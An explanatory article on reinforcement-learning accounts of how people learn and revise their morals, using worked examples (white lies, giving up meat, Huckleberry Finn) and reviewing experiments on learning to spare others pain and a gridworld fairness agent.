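# Reinforcement-learning models of how people learn and revise their morals

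## Reinforcement learning and moral learning: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent (an animal, a person or a computer program) learns to make better choices by acting, observing the result and comparing it with what it expected. The word "reinforcement" comes from animal experiments, in which psychologists used it for an event that follows a response and makes the animal more likely to repeat that response in the same situation. Engineers and artificial intelligence researchers later adopted the term for a family of mathematical methods based on the same principle. Since 2013, some psychologists and philosophers have applied these methods to morality. They want to know how people change the way they act and judge in matters such as harm and honesty, and how much of that change the mathematics of reward and expectation can explain.

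An everyday example is enough to introduce the theory's few basic terms. Nora tells her friends white lies. For instance, she tells Tom she loved his novel, though she found it dull. Sometimes such a lie has no consequences, and sometimes the friend finds out and is upset.

### The parts of a learning agent

Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a short introduction by one of the field's founders, describes an agent and an environment that interact step by step. At each step the agent is in some *state*, roughly the situation as the agent represents it, and picks an *action* from those open to it there. One step later it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. For Nora, the state is that a friend wants her opinion of something he has made. Her actions are to praise it falsely or to tell the truth. (She could also change the subject, but two options keep the arithmetic short.)

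The *reward* is the number by which a model scores an outcome as good or bad for learning. It need not represent pleasure or payment. Barto allows any single number that evaluates behaviour, including a weighted sum of several criteria, so one score of −1 could combine Tom's hurt feelings and Nora's guilt. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns these numbers to outcomes. It defines what the agent pursues for its own sake, and researchers disagree about what it contains in moral cases. A reward evaluates the action the agent took without identifying a better one. Tom's hurt gives Nora a reason to regret the lie but doesn't show her what she should have said about the novel. If a teacher supplied the right answer, this would be a different kind of learning.

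Nora's *policy* is the probability that she takes each action in each state. If she flatters half the friends who ask for her opinion and tells the rest the truth, her policy in that state gives flattery and honesty a probability of 0.5 each.

Rewards are immediate, whereas a *value* is an estimate of how much reward will follow over time from a state, or from an action in that state. The *value function* is the full set of these estimates. An action can bring a positive immediate reward but have a negative value. Suppose Tom's smile gives Nora a reward of +1, nothing happens at the next step, and at the step after that he discovers the lie, which gives her a reward of −3. Modellers usually multiply later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0, only the smile counts, and the lie has a value of +1. With γ at 0.5, its value is 1 − 0.25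 × 3, or +0.25. With γ at 0.9, it is 1 − 0.81 × 3, or −1.43. Whether the lie's value is positive or negative therefore depends on how much weight Nora gives to later rewards.

Some agents also have a *world model*, that is, beliefs about which outcomes follow from which actions. Nora's might include the belief that Tom often talks to her sister, who has heard what Nora really thinks of the book.

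None of this determines how an agent divides experience into states and actions, which matters a good deal in moral cases. If Nora classifies what she did that evening as "flattering Tom", a bad outcome makes her wary of flattering Tom, but if she classifies it as "lying", she may also become wary of lying to her employer.

### The update rule

Before she lies, Nora has some expectation of how it will go. Afterwards she has the outcome. The *prediction error* is the reward she received minus the reward she expected, and it drives the learning:

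Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the stored value of the action, r is the reward that followed, and r − Q is the prediction error. The arrow means "becomes". The *learning rate* α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error added to Q. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule of this form in 1972, in work on conditioning. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* (Lockwood and Klein-Flügge, 2020), a primer for researchers who study the social brain, still starts from this rule.

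Suppose Nora begins with no view about white lies, so that Q, the value of lying, is 0, and her learning rate is 0.2. She lies to Tom, he finds out, and the outcome is worth −1. The prediction error is −1 − 0 = −1. Multiplying this by the learning rate gives −0.2, so the value of lying falls to −0.2. She lies again, with the same result. Because she now expects a somewhat bad outcome, the error is smaller, −1 − (−0.2) = −0.8, and the value falls by 0.16 to −0.36. A third bad outcome would take it to about −0.49. Each change is smaller than the last because the outcome is closer to what Nora expected, and she would learn nothing from an outcome that matched her expectation exactly. With repeated bad outcomes, the value therefore approaches −1 without overshooting.

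The learning rate also determines how long past outcomes affect the current value. At a rate of 0.2, the most recent outcome contributes 20% of its size to that value, the one before it 16%, and the one before that about 13%. At 0.9, the figures are 90%, 9% and about 1%, so Nora's attitude to lying would depend almost entirely on how the last lie went. At either rate she stores only a single number, so she could forget both evenings with Tom and still be warier than before.

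### From values to choices

A value of −0.36 does not yet say what Nora will do. She might always take the option with the higher value, but people are less consistent than that, so most models use a rule that favours the better option without guaranteeing it. The usual one is *softmax*. With two options it gives

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^(β × [Q(truth) − Q(lie)]))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and β measures how sensitive the choice is to a difference in value. (Modellers generally call β the inverse temperature.) Let telling the truth be worth 0 and let β be 3. Before any bad experience both options are worth 0, and Nora lies half the time. After two bad outcomes the gap is 0.36, the exponent is 3 × 0.36 = 1.08, and e to the power 1.08 is about 2.94. The probability of lying is therefore 1 / 3.94, or about 25%. With β at 0 it would have stayed at 50% whatever she had learned,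 and with β at 10 the same two evenings would have cut it to about 3%.

Occasionally choosing the option that looks worse can show an agent that its estimates are wrong. If it always takes the best-looking option, it may never find this out, and Barto warns that its behaviour can then become "irretrievably suboptimal". If Nora gave up lying after the first bad evening, she would never learn whether that evening was a fluke.

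The same trap may keep people from telling the truth. The University of Chicago's *People can afford to be more honest than they think* reports 2018 experiments by the psychologists Emma Levine and Taya Cohen. In one, participants had to be completely honest with everyone in their lives for three days; in another, they had to give negative feedback to someone close to them. Across the experiments, honesty was more pleasant and brought people closer to others than they had expected, which is a positive prediction error in the terms above. Le and colleagues (2025), in *Expressed and perceived honesty benefits relationships even when couples are not accurate*, add that such misjudgements may discourage honesty. In the model, if Nora valued candour at −0.5 and lying at 0, softmax with β at 3 would have her tell the truth only about 18% of the time, and she would correct her mistake about candour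 only on those occasions. The Chicago report compares forecasts with experience, but it does not establish that participants afterwards became more honest at the pace the update rule predicts.

Researchers can't observe α or β directly, so they record a series of choices and search for the values that make those choices most probable. A good fit doesn't prove that people learn this way, because other processes can produce similar behaviour. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, therefore advise fitting plausible alternative models to the same data. One of their examples is a model in which a person tends to repeat recent choices, whether or not those choices were rewarded. Similarly, someone who hasn't told a white lie for a month may have learned that lies end badly, or may just have got used to not telling them.

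### Delayed outcomes, separate stores and world models

The consequences of a lie often arrive late, after many other decisions, so a learner has to work out which decision was responsible. *Temporal-difference learning* handles this by treating the value of the next state as if it were part of the reward. The prediction error becomes r + γV − Q, where V is the current value of the state the action led to. Suppose Nora's false praise brings no immediate reward or penalty but leads Tom to ask her to speak at his book launch, and the launch goes badly, at −1. The first time this happens, only the invitation loses value, dropping from 0 to −0.2. The next time her praise leads to an invitation, the error for the lie, with γ at 0.9, is 0 + 0.9 × (−0.2) − 0 = −0.18. The value of lying falls by a fifth of that, to about −0.04, before any launch has taken place. Over many repetitions, the loss of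 value spreads back from the outcome to the choice that began the chain, without Nora having to remember or understand the chain.

The learner described so far stores only values and bases its choices on them. An *actor-critic* model stores the policy and the values separately. The critic holds estimates of how good each state is, and the actor holds tendencies to act. After each action, the model compares the result with the critic's estimate and uses the difference to correct that estimate and to make the actor more or less likely to repeat the action. Barto and two colleagues used such a model in 1983 to learn to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. The separation is relevant to human conduct because the values and the policy can change at different speeds. Nora may already expect trouble after flattering someone, yet still flatter people almost as often as before.

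*Model-free learning* stores a value for an action based on past results, without representing why they occurred. *Model-based learning* learns a world model and uses it to work out an action's value from its expected outcomes. Suppose Tom announces that he will remortgage his house to publish the novel himself. Nora can use her world model to see at once that praise has become dangerous, but her model-free value for lying stays at −0.36 until she lies again and experiences the result.

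### Moral learning and moral revision

*Moral learning* is any lasting change, through experience or thought, in what a person does or judges to be right. If Nora avoids flattering people for one evening because her sister is at the table, she has not learned, because the change doesn't last. If she flatters people less from then on, she has learned, even if she can't say why and would still defend white lies in conversation. *Moral revision* is moral learning that replaces a moral view or commitment the person already held. Nora has revised her view if she used to insist that kind lies do no wrong and now thinks they do. If she had never thought about white lies before growing wary of them, she has learned without revising a view.

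The philosopher Peter Railton uses the first term more strictly. In *Moral Learning* (2017), he calls learning "a success term", meaning that to learn is to get something right. He looks for marks of a moral point of view that rival theories share, without trying to settle which theory is correct. These include impartiality, consistency, independence from special authority and a direct concern with harm and benefit to anyone affected. The wider definition leaves open whether a change is an improvement. That makes it safer for describing the update rule, because the same equation with the same learning rate would have made Nora a more practised liar if Tom and his friends had sulked at every honest remark and rewarded flattery.

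Railton's conception is also broader than established theories of how people acquire morality. *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* recounts that these theories mostly concern the young. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, for example, described a series of developmental stages. Railton holds that people form moral expectations with the same general-purpose processes they use to learn about the physical and social world, and that they keep learning from failed expectations all their lives. In his view, they can end up with moral concepts that nobody around them taught.

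### How the approach reached moral psychology

Reinforcement learning reached the study of morality through neuroscience. In the 1990s neuroscientists found that short bursts of activity in dopamine neurons of the midbrain behave much like a prediction error. Researchers then used learning models to calculate a prediction error for each trial of an experiment and looked for matching activity in brain scans. Social neuroscientists adopted the method to study prediction errors about social outcomes, as when a person expects an action to help someone and it does not, or expects to be liked and is not. According to Lockwood and Klein-Flügge, the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, tracks prediction errors in both social and non-social tasks. They take this as a sign of a general learning mechanism rather than a special pleasure in helping others. This makes it plausible that reinforcement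 learning extends to morality, but it cannot show that moral judgements form in the same way.

Two papers made that extension in 2013, one by the psychologist Fiery Cushman and the other *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013). Both connected the aversion to harmful actions with model-free learning and the concern for consequences with model-based reasoning. In May 2015, psychologists and philosophers met in Ann Arbor, Michigan, for the *Workshop on Moral Learning* (2015). The programme lists Railton, Crockett and Cushman among the speakers, and Cushman's talk was titled "How Can a Reinforcement Learning Model of Morality Possibly be Right?"

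A special issue of the journal *Cognition* on moral learning followed in 2017. In its introduction, *Moral Learning*, Cushman, Kumar and Railton (2017) observe that fifteen years of research into the mechanisms of moral judgement had overshadowed the question of how people learn them. Railton reports in his own contribution that when he asked Google for a graph of how often the phrase "moral learning" had appeared in books since 1950, it came back blank. Besides reinforcement learning, some contributors used Bayesian inference, a method for revising beliefs in proportion to evidence. Greene (2017) drew on the distinction between model-free and model-based learning to argue that even very sophisticated learning can leave people with misguided intuitions. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, still present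 reinforcement learning as one of several proposed mechanisms, but extend it from particular actions to general ways of making moral decisions.

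## What can change when a person changes morally

Ines used to eat meat and has stopped. She may have learned something about farms, started to care about animals, or moved in with a vegetarian and wanted to avoid tension at dinner. We could call any of these a change in her morals, but in a reinforcement-learning model they are changes to different quantities, and which of them happened affects how she will act when her circumstances change.

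In 2018 the psychologists Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman used a single reinforcement-learning framework to compare rival theories of why people comply with social norms, the rules by which a community marks behaviour as acceptable or not. They asked which variable in a person's decision a norm might alter, and considered five: the world model, the reward function, the stored values of actions, the set of actions the person considers, and the set of states into which she divides situations. Someone who follows a norm for fear of punishment has a world model in which breaking it leads to punishment, while for someone who dislikes breaking it regardless of the consequences, the norm has altered the reward function.

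The list also applies to moral changes that no norm caused, because a documentary or a bout of food poisoning can alter the same variables. It still needs the policy, which an actor-critic model stores separately from the values. It also needs the *decision strategy*, a person's general way of deciding, such as following moral rules or using *cost-benefit reasoning* (comparing the foreseeable good and bad effects of the options).

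### Six ways to give up meat

Ines has lunch in a canteen that offers beef stew and bean stew. She values the taste of the beef at +2 and the taste of the beans at +1. She scores an animal's suffering at −3, but thinks there is only a 10% chance that the cow suffered. The beef is worth 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7 to her, so she takes it. Then she sees a film about cattle farming and puts the chance at 90%. The beef is now worth 2 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7, so she takes the beans. Only her *world model* has changed. If the canteen switched to beef grown from cells, she would go back to the beef once she believed that no animal was involved.

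In another version of the story Ines always put the chance at 90%, but the cow's suffering counted for nothing with her, so the beef was worth the full +2. What changes is her *reward function*: she comes to score suffering at −3, and the beef drops to −0.7. She too would eat cell-grown beef. In fact the two versions of Ines now have the same beliefs and the same rewards, and nothing on the canteen's menu could tell them apart. The difference shows in the rest of her life. The Ines who learned about cattle had always minded suffering, so she never wore fur, knowing how farmers produce it. The Ines whose reward function changed used to wear a fur collar without a thought and now gives it up along with the beef. (Her reward function could also have changed in another way. If she came to score the eating of flesh as bad in itself, cell-grown beef would be no better than the old kind.)

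A *stored value* can change without a new belief or a new concern. Ines lives with Paul, who turns silent and miserable whenever she cooks beef. She starts with a stored value of +1 for cooking beef and 0 for cooking beans, and each beef dinner is worth −1. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of cooking beef falls to 0.6, then 0.28, then 0.02, and after the fourth dinner it is −0.18, below the value of cooking beans. Ines may not be able to say why beef has lost its appeal. Then a shop begins to sell cell-grown beef, and Paul says he would love some. If Ines counts this as "cooking beef", the stored value stays at −0.18 until she cooks it. One happy dinner, worth +1, would raise it to about 0.06.

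Her *policy* might change instead. The canteen serves only beans for a year, and she gets so used to taking them that she carries on after the beef returns. She would still say the beef stew is better if asked, and she sees nothing wrong with eating it. She walks past cell-grown beef out of the same habit, until something makes her stop and think.

Or beef may have dropped out of the *set of options* she considers, just as most people never think of a neighbour's dog as food. If so, a cheaper or tastier beef stew won't tempt Ines, because she never gets as far as valuing it. Cell-grown beef wouldn't tempt her either, though if a friend asked her directly what was wrong with it, she might find she had no objection.

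Finally, Ines may have changed her *decision strategy*, adopting a rule against meat instead of weighing up each meal. Offered cell-grown beef, she now asks whether it counts as meat, when before she would have asked whether it hurt anyone. If she now trusts rules over case-by-case weighing in general, she should also grow stricter in other areas, such as keeping promises.

These changes differ in how easily other people can bring them about. Morris and Cushman suggest that stored values and reward functions are more "encapsulated" than the world model, meaning that fewer types of experience can change them. If the film had changed only Ines's beliefs, a newspaper article discrediting it could lead her to return to beef, but the article would do little to undo the effect of four bad dinners with Paul. Morris and Cushman consider it unknown how encapsulated the sets of options and states are.

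### Telling the changes apart

An observer sees only a woman eating beans. To find out which change led her to eat them, the observer has to alter something and watch what she does.

*Devaluation* tests whether a behaviour continues after its outcome loses value. In animal experiments, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then spoil the food, for instance by pairing it with illness. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reproduces the procedure in a reinforcement-learning model by changing the reward for the food from +1 to −1. The lever delivers nothing during the test, because otherwise the rat could learn from the spoiled food and even a stored value would fall. A rat that works out what pressing will bring presses less straight away, whereas a rat with only a stored value keeps pressing. Similarly, if Paul develops a passion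 for steak and Ines still cooks beans to keep the peace, she is probably relying on a stored value or a fixed policy.

A related test keeps the value of the outcome the same but breaks its link with the action. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes experiments in which animals receive the reward whether or not they press the lever, and they press it less. Ines would face the human equivalent if she learned that the caterer orders the same amount of beef whatever she chooses. She would care about cows as much as before, but choosing beans would no longer spare any. If sparing cows was her only reason for choosing beans, she might as well have the beef, but if she followed a rule against eating meat, she would still choose beans.

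Devaluation is harder to interpret in people than this suggests. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, that all failed to make people's responses more habitual through repetition. Most people seem to adjust when an outcome loses its value. In *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain*, participants still responded for a devalued outcome about 10% of the time, but they also made errors about 7% of the time when the outcome was still worth having.

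*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) examines people who keep working for an outcome after it has lost its value. The researchers trained 107 students, for one day or three, to press keys for two outcomes that earned them money, then told them that one of the outcomes would now cost them money. Both groups pressed much less for it. Overall, 71 students adjusted clearly and 36 less so. Clear adjustment was more common in the three-day group (40 of 52) than in the one-day group (31 of 55), the opposite of what we would expect if practice made habits. The 36 also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the others did, which suggests that some had misunderstood the change and were still pursuing the outcome. In two earlier studies, participants ate a food until they were full of it, but most then hardly adjusted, and the investigators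 concluded that one day of training was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed those data and again found that apparent habits were more likely when the food had kept some of its appeal.

This matters for moral cases, where one action usually serves several ends. If Ines turns down cell-grown beef, she may be acting from habit, but she may also doubt the label or enjoy belonging to a circle of vegetarian friends. Her refusal is evidence of habit only if abstaining no longer gets her anything she wants, and an experimenter could hardly arrange that. On the other hand, three days of key presses may be a poor guide to habits formed over thirty years of Sunday roasts. Time pressure also matters. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people fell back on habit when they had to respond fast but followed their goals when they had longer to prepare. Ines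 may therefore choose differently at the head of an impatient queue than she would at home.

A *transfer* test puts a learner in a new situation to show what it learned in the old one. Suppose a rat finds food by turning right at a junction. It may have learned to make that turn, or it may have learned where the food is. *Place vs. Response Learning* traces this distinction through the history of maze research. If the rat starts from the opposite side, a right turn takes it away from the food, so its choice shows which it learned. For Ines, the equivalent test is how she responds to fur and eggs. The stored value that Paul's silences produced should spread only to things she classes with cooking beef, perhaps lamb chops but not leather shoes, whereas a new concern about suffering should spread to everything she believes causes suffering.

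Ines may keep eating eggs either because she doesn't care about hens' suffering or because she doesn't know that hens suffer. Telling her that they do can help show which is true. If she gives up eggs the same week, the only obstacle was her world model, which was missing that fact.

What Ines does when *observers leave* is only a partial test of her sincerity. Suppose she travels alone to a city where nobody knows her. If she abstained only because she expected disapproval, she now expects none and orders the steak. If she still abstains, she may have internalised the norm. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* quotes two definitions of this. On one, a person's own shame and guilt help to enforce the norm. On the other, following the norm has become an end in itself. Dining alone can't show which applies, because she can still feel guilt when nobody is watching.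 She may also abstain because of a stored value, the −0.18 she learned from Paul's silences. Although she no longer lives with Paul, that value won't be corrected unless she eats beef again, so it could keep her abstaining for the rest of her life.

One person may abstain for several of these reasons at once. Westra and Andrews argue in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* that no single psychological system explains why people follow norms, so a result for Ines at home need not hold for Ines abroad.

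### Acting one way and judging another

People often act against their own moral judgments. Someone may say that eating meat is wrong and still eat it. Philosophers have taken more interest in people whose actions are better than their moral judgments, and their standard example is Huckleberry Finn.

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck, a boy from slave-owning Missouri, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they near free territory, Huck's conscience begins to torment him. He believes that Jim belongs to Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm, and that helping Jim escape is robbing her. When Jim adds that he will steal his own children out of slavery if he can't buy them, Huck is horrified. He resolves to turn Jim in, and at once feels "light as a feather". As he paddles off to do it, Jim calls after him that Huck is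 his only friend. Two men hunting for runaways ask Huck whether the man on the raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white.

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, introduced the episode to philosophy as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. He points out that all the reasons Huck has, which concern property and ingratitude, support his conscience. Against them Huck has only a feeling, which weakens his resolve when Jim speaks to him. Bennett defines sympathy as a feeling for someone in a bad situation, not a judgment about what one ought to do. It never occurs to Huck that nobody can own a person, and he thinks he lied out of weakness.

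An actor-critic model could explain why Huck experiences his own decent act as a failure of nerve, but a modeller would have to show why the critic changed so much less than the actor. On this account, the critic learned its value estimates in Missouri, where everyone condemned helping a runaway, and the actor learned its policy on the raft, where being good to Jim turned out well day after day. The policy then produces an action to which the critic assigns a low value. In the standard model, however, the same prediction errors update both the actor and the critic, so the good days on the raft should have raised Huck's estimate of helping Jim as well as his tendency to do it.

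Treating Huck's moral judgment as a value at all raises a deeper difficulty. Back on the raft he feels wretched, but he concludes that he would feel just as bad if he had given Jim up, since "the wages is just the same". If Huck's reward is how he will feel, his two options have equal values, and softmax gives each a probability of 50%. Yet on Bennett's reading he is in no doubt about which option was wrong. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the general point that a norm assesses an action against a standard and not by anyone's preference. Huck can judge that helping Jim falls short of the standard without expecting to be worse off for it.

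Arpaly's *Moral Worth* (2002) asks why Huck Finn can't turn Jim in. If some primitive mechanism stops him, like the one that makes people favour animals with big eyes, he does right by accident and deserves no credit. On Arpaly's reading, Huck keeps noticing over weeks of talk, without reflecting on it, that Jim is a person much like himself, with the same language and superstitions. He even finds himself apologising to Jim, which his society would think absurd. Huck can't turn Jim in largely because he has come to see him as a person. That is a moral reason, and Huck acts on it although he could not state it and believes he is doing wrong. Arpaly calls him "a good boy with imperfect knowledge". Sliwa (2016) disagrees that Huck deserves credit, holding that an action has moral worth only if the agent knows that it is right.

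The conflict between policy and value function leaves out what Huck is responding to. A policy that protects Jim 95% of the time is the same policy whether Huck is responding to Jim's personhood or to something like big eyes. Morris and Cushman's remaining variable, the set of states, comes closer to capturing this difference. Huck may once have represented his situation as "with Miss Watson's runaway" and now represents it as "with a friend in danger", so that whatever he has learned about friends applies. Transfer can test this, because if Huck has come to see Jim as a person, he should treat him as one in other situations. The novel's closing chapters complicate this reading, since Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's callous and needless games at Jim's expense. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, gives these chapters great weight and sees Huck as deeply flawed. Even successful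 transfer would show only which feature Huck responds to. The claim that this feature is also what makes helping Jim right is a moral one, and no variable in the model represents it.

A more recent paper, Arpaly's *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, proposes a test rather like devaluation, applied to the moral verdict. In the test, a very clever teacher convinces two good people that morality requires something they have always rightly refused to do. Diana, who cares about doing what is right as such, starts doing it. Deirdre, who cares about the things that make acts right, such as other people's welfare, keeps refusing and says that in that case she doesn't want to be right. One could test Ines the same way by persuading her that eating meat is morally fine and then watching what she orders. Arpaly adds that a gap between conviction and conduct needn't involve a crisis or strong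 emotion, giving the example of Ted, who thinks drinking is immoral but buys a friend in trouble a drink because it will do her good.

Huck himself may not be such a case. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, points to a line Twain added to the scene for a reading tour that began in 1895. In it Huck, paddling away from the raft, can't tell "whether I was doing right or doing wrong". This suggests that Huck no longer has a settled judgment to act against. Arpaly has said that her argument doesn't depend on reading Twain correctly, which is fair if the question is whether a person could be like her Huck. Holton replies that such people are probably rare, because most of us like to think well of ourselves and would notice a good motive if we had one. Sympathy also tends to change our beliefs to match it, much as seeing something usually makes us believe it is there.

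If so, a gap like Huck's should often close, and a change in the judgment can close it. Bennett's example of such moral revision is the poet Wilfred Owen, whose experiences in the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a virtual pacifist. In "Dulce et Decorum Est" Owen describes a man choking in a gas attack and calls it a lie that dying for one's country is sweet and fitting. Huck can't imagine a morality other than the one he was brought up with, so instead of revising it he decides to stop bothering about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest.

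## What serves as reward in moral learning, and what a reward cannot express

Huck expected to feel equally bad whether he protected Jim or gave him up, so a model that takes his future feelings as the reward can't explain why he thought one choice was wrong. Perhaps his reward was something else, such as Jim's safety or the approval of people in Missouri. The update rule works with any reward expressed as a number, so anyone who uses it to explain moral learning has to say what the number stands for.

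### Three meanings of "reward"

In everyday speech, a reward is an event in the world, such as a payment or a friend's thanks. In the equations, it is a number inside the learner. Both are easily confused with the goodness of the outcome. If a bully enjoys his victim's tears, the tears are an event that he scores at +1. He learns to cause more of them by the same rule by which Nora learned to tell fewer lies, even though the outcome is bad.

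A learner's internal reward can have two functions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a reward that defines the task from "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn the task efficiently. When parents praise a child for owning up to a broken window, he may be after the praise itself, or the praise may lead him to value honesty for its own sake. He would behave differently in the two cases if he moved to a boarding school where nobody praised him.

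### Another person's pain

Jim's fear or relief is a natural candidate for Huck's reward, and several laboratories have tested whether people learn from what happens to someone else. In *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*, Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues (2023) set the learner's own gain against another person's pain. Participants chose repeatedly between two abstract symbols without knowing at first what either would bring. The "lucrative" symbol had an 80% chance of paying them the larger of two sums and an 80% chance of giving another person a painful shock to the hand. The "considerate" symbol usually paid the smaller sum and usually gave a shock too weak to hurt. After each choice, participants saw the payment and a video of a face reacting to the shock. The videos were prerecorded, and the participants' choices did not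 cause anyone to be shocked.

Seventy-nine people did the task online and 27 took part in a separate brain-imaging study. Online, 29 mostly spared the other person, 24 mostly took the money and 26 showed no clear preference. In the imaging study, where participants had met the supposed victim and believed they were watching the shocks live, 13 mostly spared the victim and only 3 mostly took the money.

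Fornari and colleagues compared three models of how people learn from such mixed outcomes, along with a model that chose at random. In each learning model, a good result counts as +1 and a bad one as −1, money has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and shocks have a weight of 1 − *w*. In the *combined* model, the learner stores only the sum of the weighted scores. In the *early-weighting* model, she stores separate expectations for money and shocks but applies the weights as she learns, so she learns little about an outcome she cares little about. In the *late-weighting* model, she learns about both outcomes equally well and applies the weights only when she chooses.

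The three models predict almost the same choices as long as both money and shocks remain possible outcomes. To tell the models apart, the researchers used a form of devaluation. After ten trials, they announced that either the money or the shocks would stop, then looked at the next choice, which participants made before seeing any new outcome.

Suppose a participant cares mostly about the other person, with *w* at 0.1, and has learned the odds perfectly. The average money value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the lucrative symbol and −0.6 for the considerate one, and for shocks these values are reversed. The shocks then stop. If she stored only combined values, the lucrative symbol is still worth 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.48 to her and the considerate one +0.48. Under softmax with β at 3, she takes the lucrative symbol about 5% of the time, although choosing the considerate one no longer spares the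 other person any shocks. With late weighting, she compares 0.6 with −0.6 and takes the lucrative symbol about 97% of the time. With early weighting, she has learned only a tenth of that difference and takes it about 59% of the time.

The early-weighting model predicted the participants' choices best. People with a clear preference began choosing roughly evenly between the symbols when the outcome that had guided them disappeared, but carried on as before when the other outcome disappeared. So people seem to track benefits to themselves and harm to others separately, but learn more about whichever matters more to them. Their answers to direct questions fit this, because they knew something about the odds of both outcomes but distinguished the symbols more sharply on the outcome they favoured.

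The warning that an outcome might disappear could itself have taught participants to keep the two outcomes separate. Fornari and colleagues accept this, but point out that late weighting would then have served participants even better. They also concede that they didn't test whether some people followed a simple rule, such as switching after several bad results in a row. Still, the weight *w* seems to capture something real about a person beyond this task. In the imaging study, people with a low weight on money also gave up more money in a different task to reduce someone's pain. Scores on an empathy questionnaire did not predict how much they gave.

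The brain scans suggest that registering harm and caring about it are partly separate. Activity in a network that responds to the sight of pain followed the prediction errors for shocks, but did not measurably depend on how much weight the participant gave to shocks. The response in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in valuing options, did depend on that weight. Only 25 people were scanned, so the study could have missed a weak dependence in the pain network.

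Harm might also affect learning by making the profit from it less rewarding. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* reports that people who were especially reluctant to profit from shocking others showed a weaker response to money earned that way in the dorsal striatum, part of the brain's valuation network. But less rewarding profit cannot explain why considerate participants in the experiment by Fornari and colleagues went on avoiding the shocks after the money had stopped. They must have given the shocks themselves a negative score.

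Lockwood, Apps and colleagues removed the conflict in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy* (2016). Their participants learned which symbols tended to earn rewards for themselves, for another person or for no one. They learned to benefit the other person, but more slowly than they learned to benefit themselves, and more empathic people learned to benefit the other person faster. The subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, an area at the lower front of the brain, signalled prediction errors only when the other person stood to gain.

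The order reversed when the outcome was pain instead of money. In *When Implicit Prosociality Trumps Selfishness*, Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues (2020) had 96 men aged 18 to 35 learn to avoid painful shocks, in some blocks for themselves and in others for a man sitting next to the scanner. They chose better for him than for themselves. According to the fitted model, this was because their choices for him followed the values they had learned more closely, which corresponds to a higher β in softmax. It isn't clear how far the result extends beyond young men. But the two studies together are hard to reconcile with a reward function that counts everyone else's welfare at a fixed fraction of one's own.

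Studies of people with brain damage can show whether a brain area is necessary for learning, which scans can't. Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, gave a version of Lockwood's task to 28 people with damage to that region, 21 with damage elsewhere and 124 with none. Relative to both other groups, people with ventromedial damage learned less well for another person than when no one benefited. Damage to the subgenual area in particular disrupted learning for others. Lockwood, O'Nell and Apps (2020), in *Anterior cingulate cortex*, discuss a related finding in monkeys that separates the learning signal from the conduct it produces. Monkeys without this part of the brain can't learn which new actions help others, but they still perform the helpful actions they learned earlier.

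### Praise, guilt and one's own verdict

Praise and blame are easier to observe than another person's relief, but they are also a form of communication. A rebuke may hurt a child, who may also learn from it what his teacher expects. Scoring the rebuke at −1 represents only the hurt.

People can feel guilty when no one is watching, but usually they feel guilty because they believe they have done wrong, so a model with guilt as its reward already contains a moral judgement. The same is true of satisfaction at having done one's duty. The review *norms and the flexibility of moral action* links keeping norms of fairness, altruism, trust and cooperation to brain regions that process reward, and breaking them to regions that deal with conflict and self-control. This could mean that people find it rewarding to do what they think is right. But the review also explains norm-keeping by reciprocity,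 so people may instead be pleased because they expect a favour in return.

A model could use the person's own verdict on what she did as the reward, instead of her feelings. Maier and colleagues do this when they model how people come to rely on moral rules or on cost-benefit reasoning. This would explain why Huck believes he did wrong even though he expected to feel no worse for it. But it also predicts that he should become more likely to give Jim up, since he judges protecting him to be wrong. That doesn't happen, so Huck's verdicts can't be his only reward.

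### How much fairness a designer puts in

It is easy to see where an artificial agent's verdicts come from, because somebody has to write the reward function. The philosopher Julia Haas proposes to study human moral cognition with *gridworlds*, simple simulated environments in which an agent moves from square to square and learns from rewards. In *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, Haas describes one where the agent learns to trade off profit against fairness. The benchmark is human behaviour in the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the split. Haas wants the agent to match what people do in the game, without assuming that the game explains how fairness works.

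The agent learns which offer earns the most reward, but the designer decides whether the reward penalizes unequal shares, and by how much. Suppose the agent has €10 to divide, and people reject offers below €3. If money is the only reward, the agent learns by trial and error to offer €3, and it would stop being generous if it met people who accepted any offer. Now suppose the designer subtracts an amount *k* from the reward for every euro of difference between the two shares. Offering €3 leaves shares of €7 and €3 and is worth 7 − 4*k*, while an equal split is worth 5. If *k* is 0.4, the low offer is worth 5.4 and the agent makes it. If *k* is 0.6, the low offer is worth 4.6 and the agent splits the money equally.

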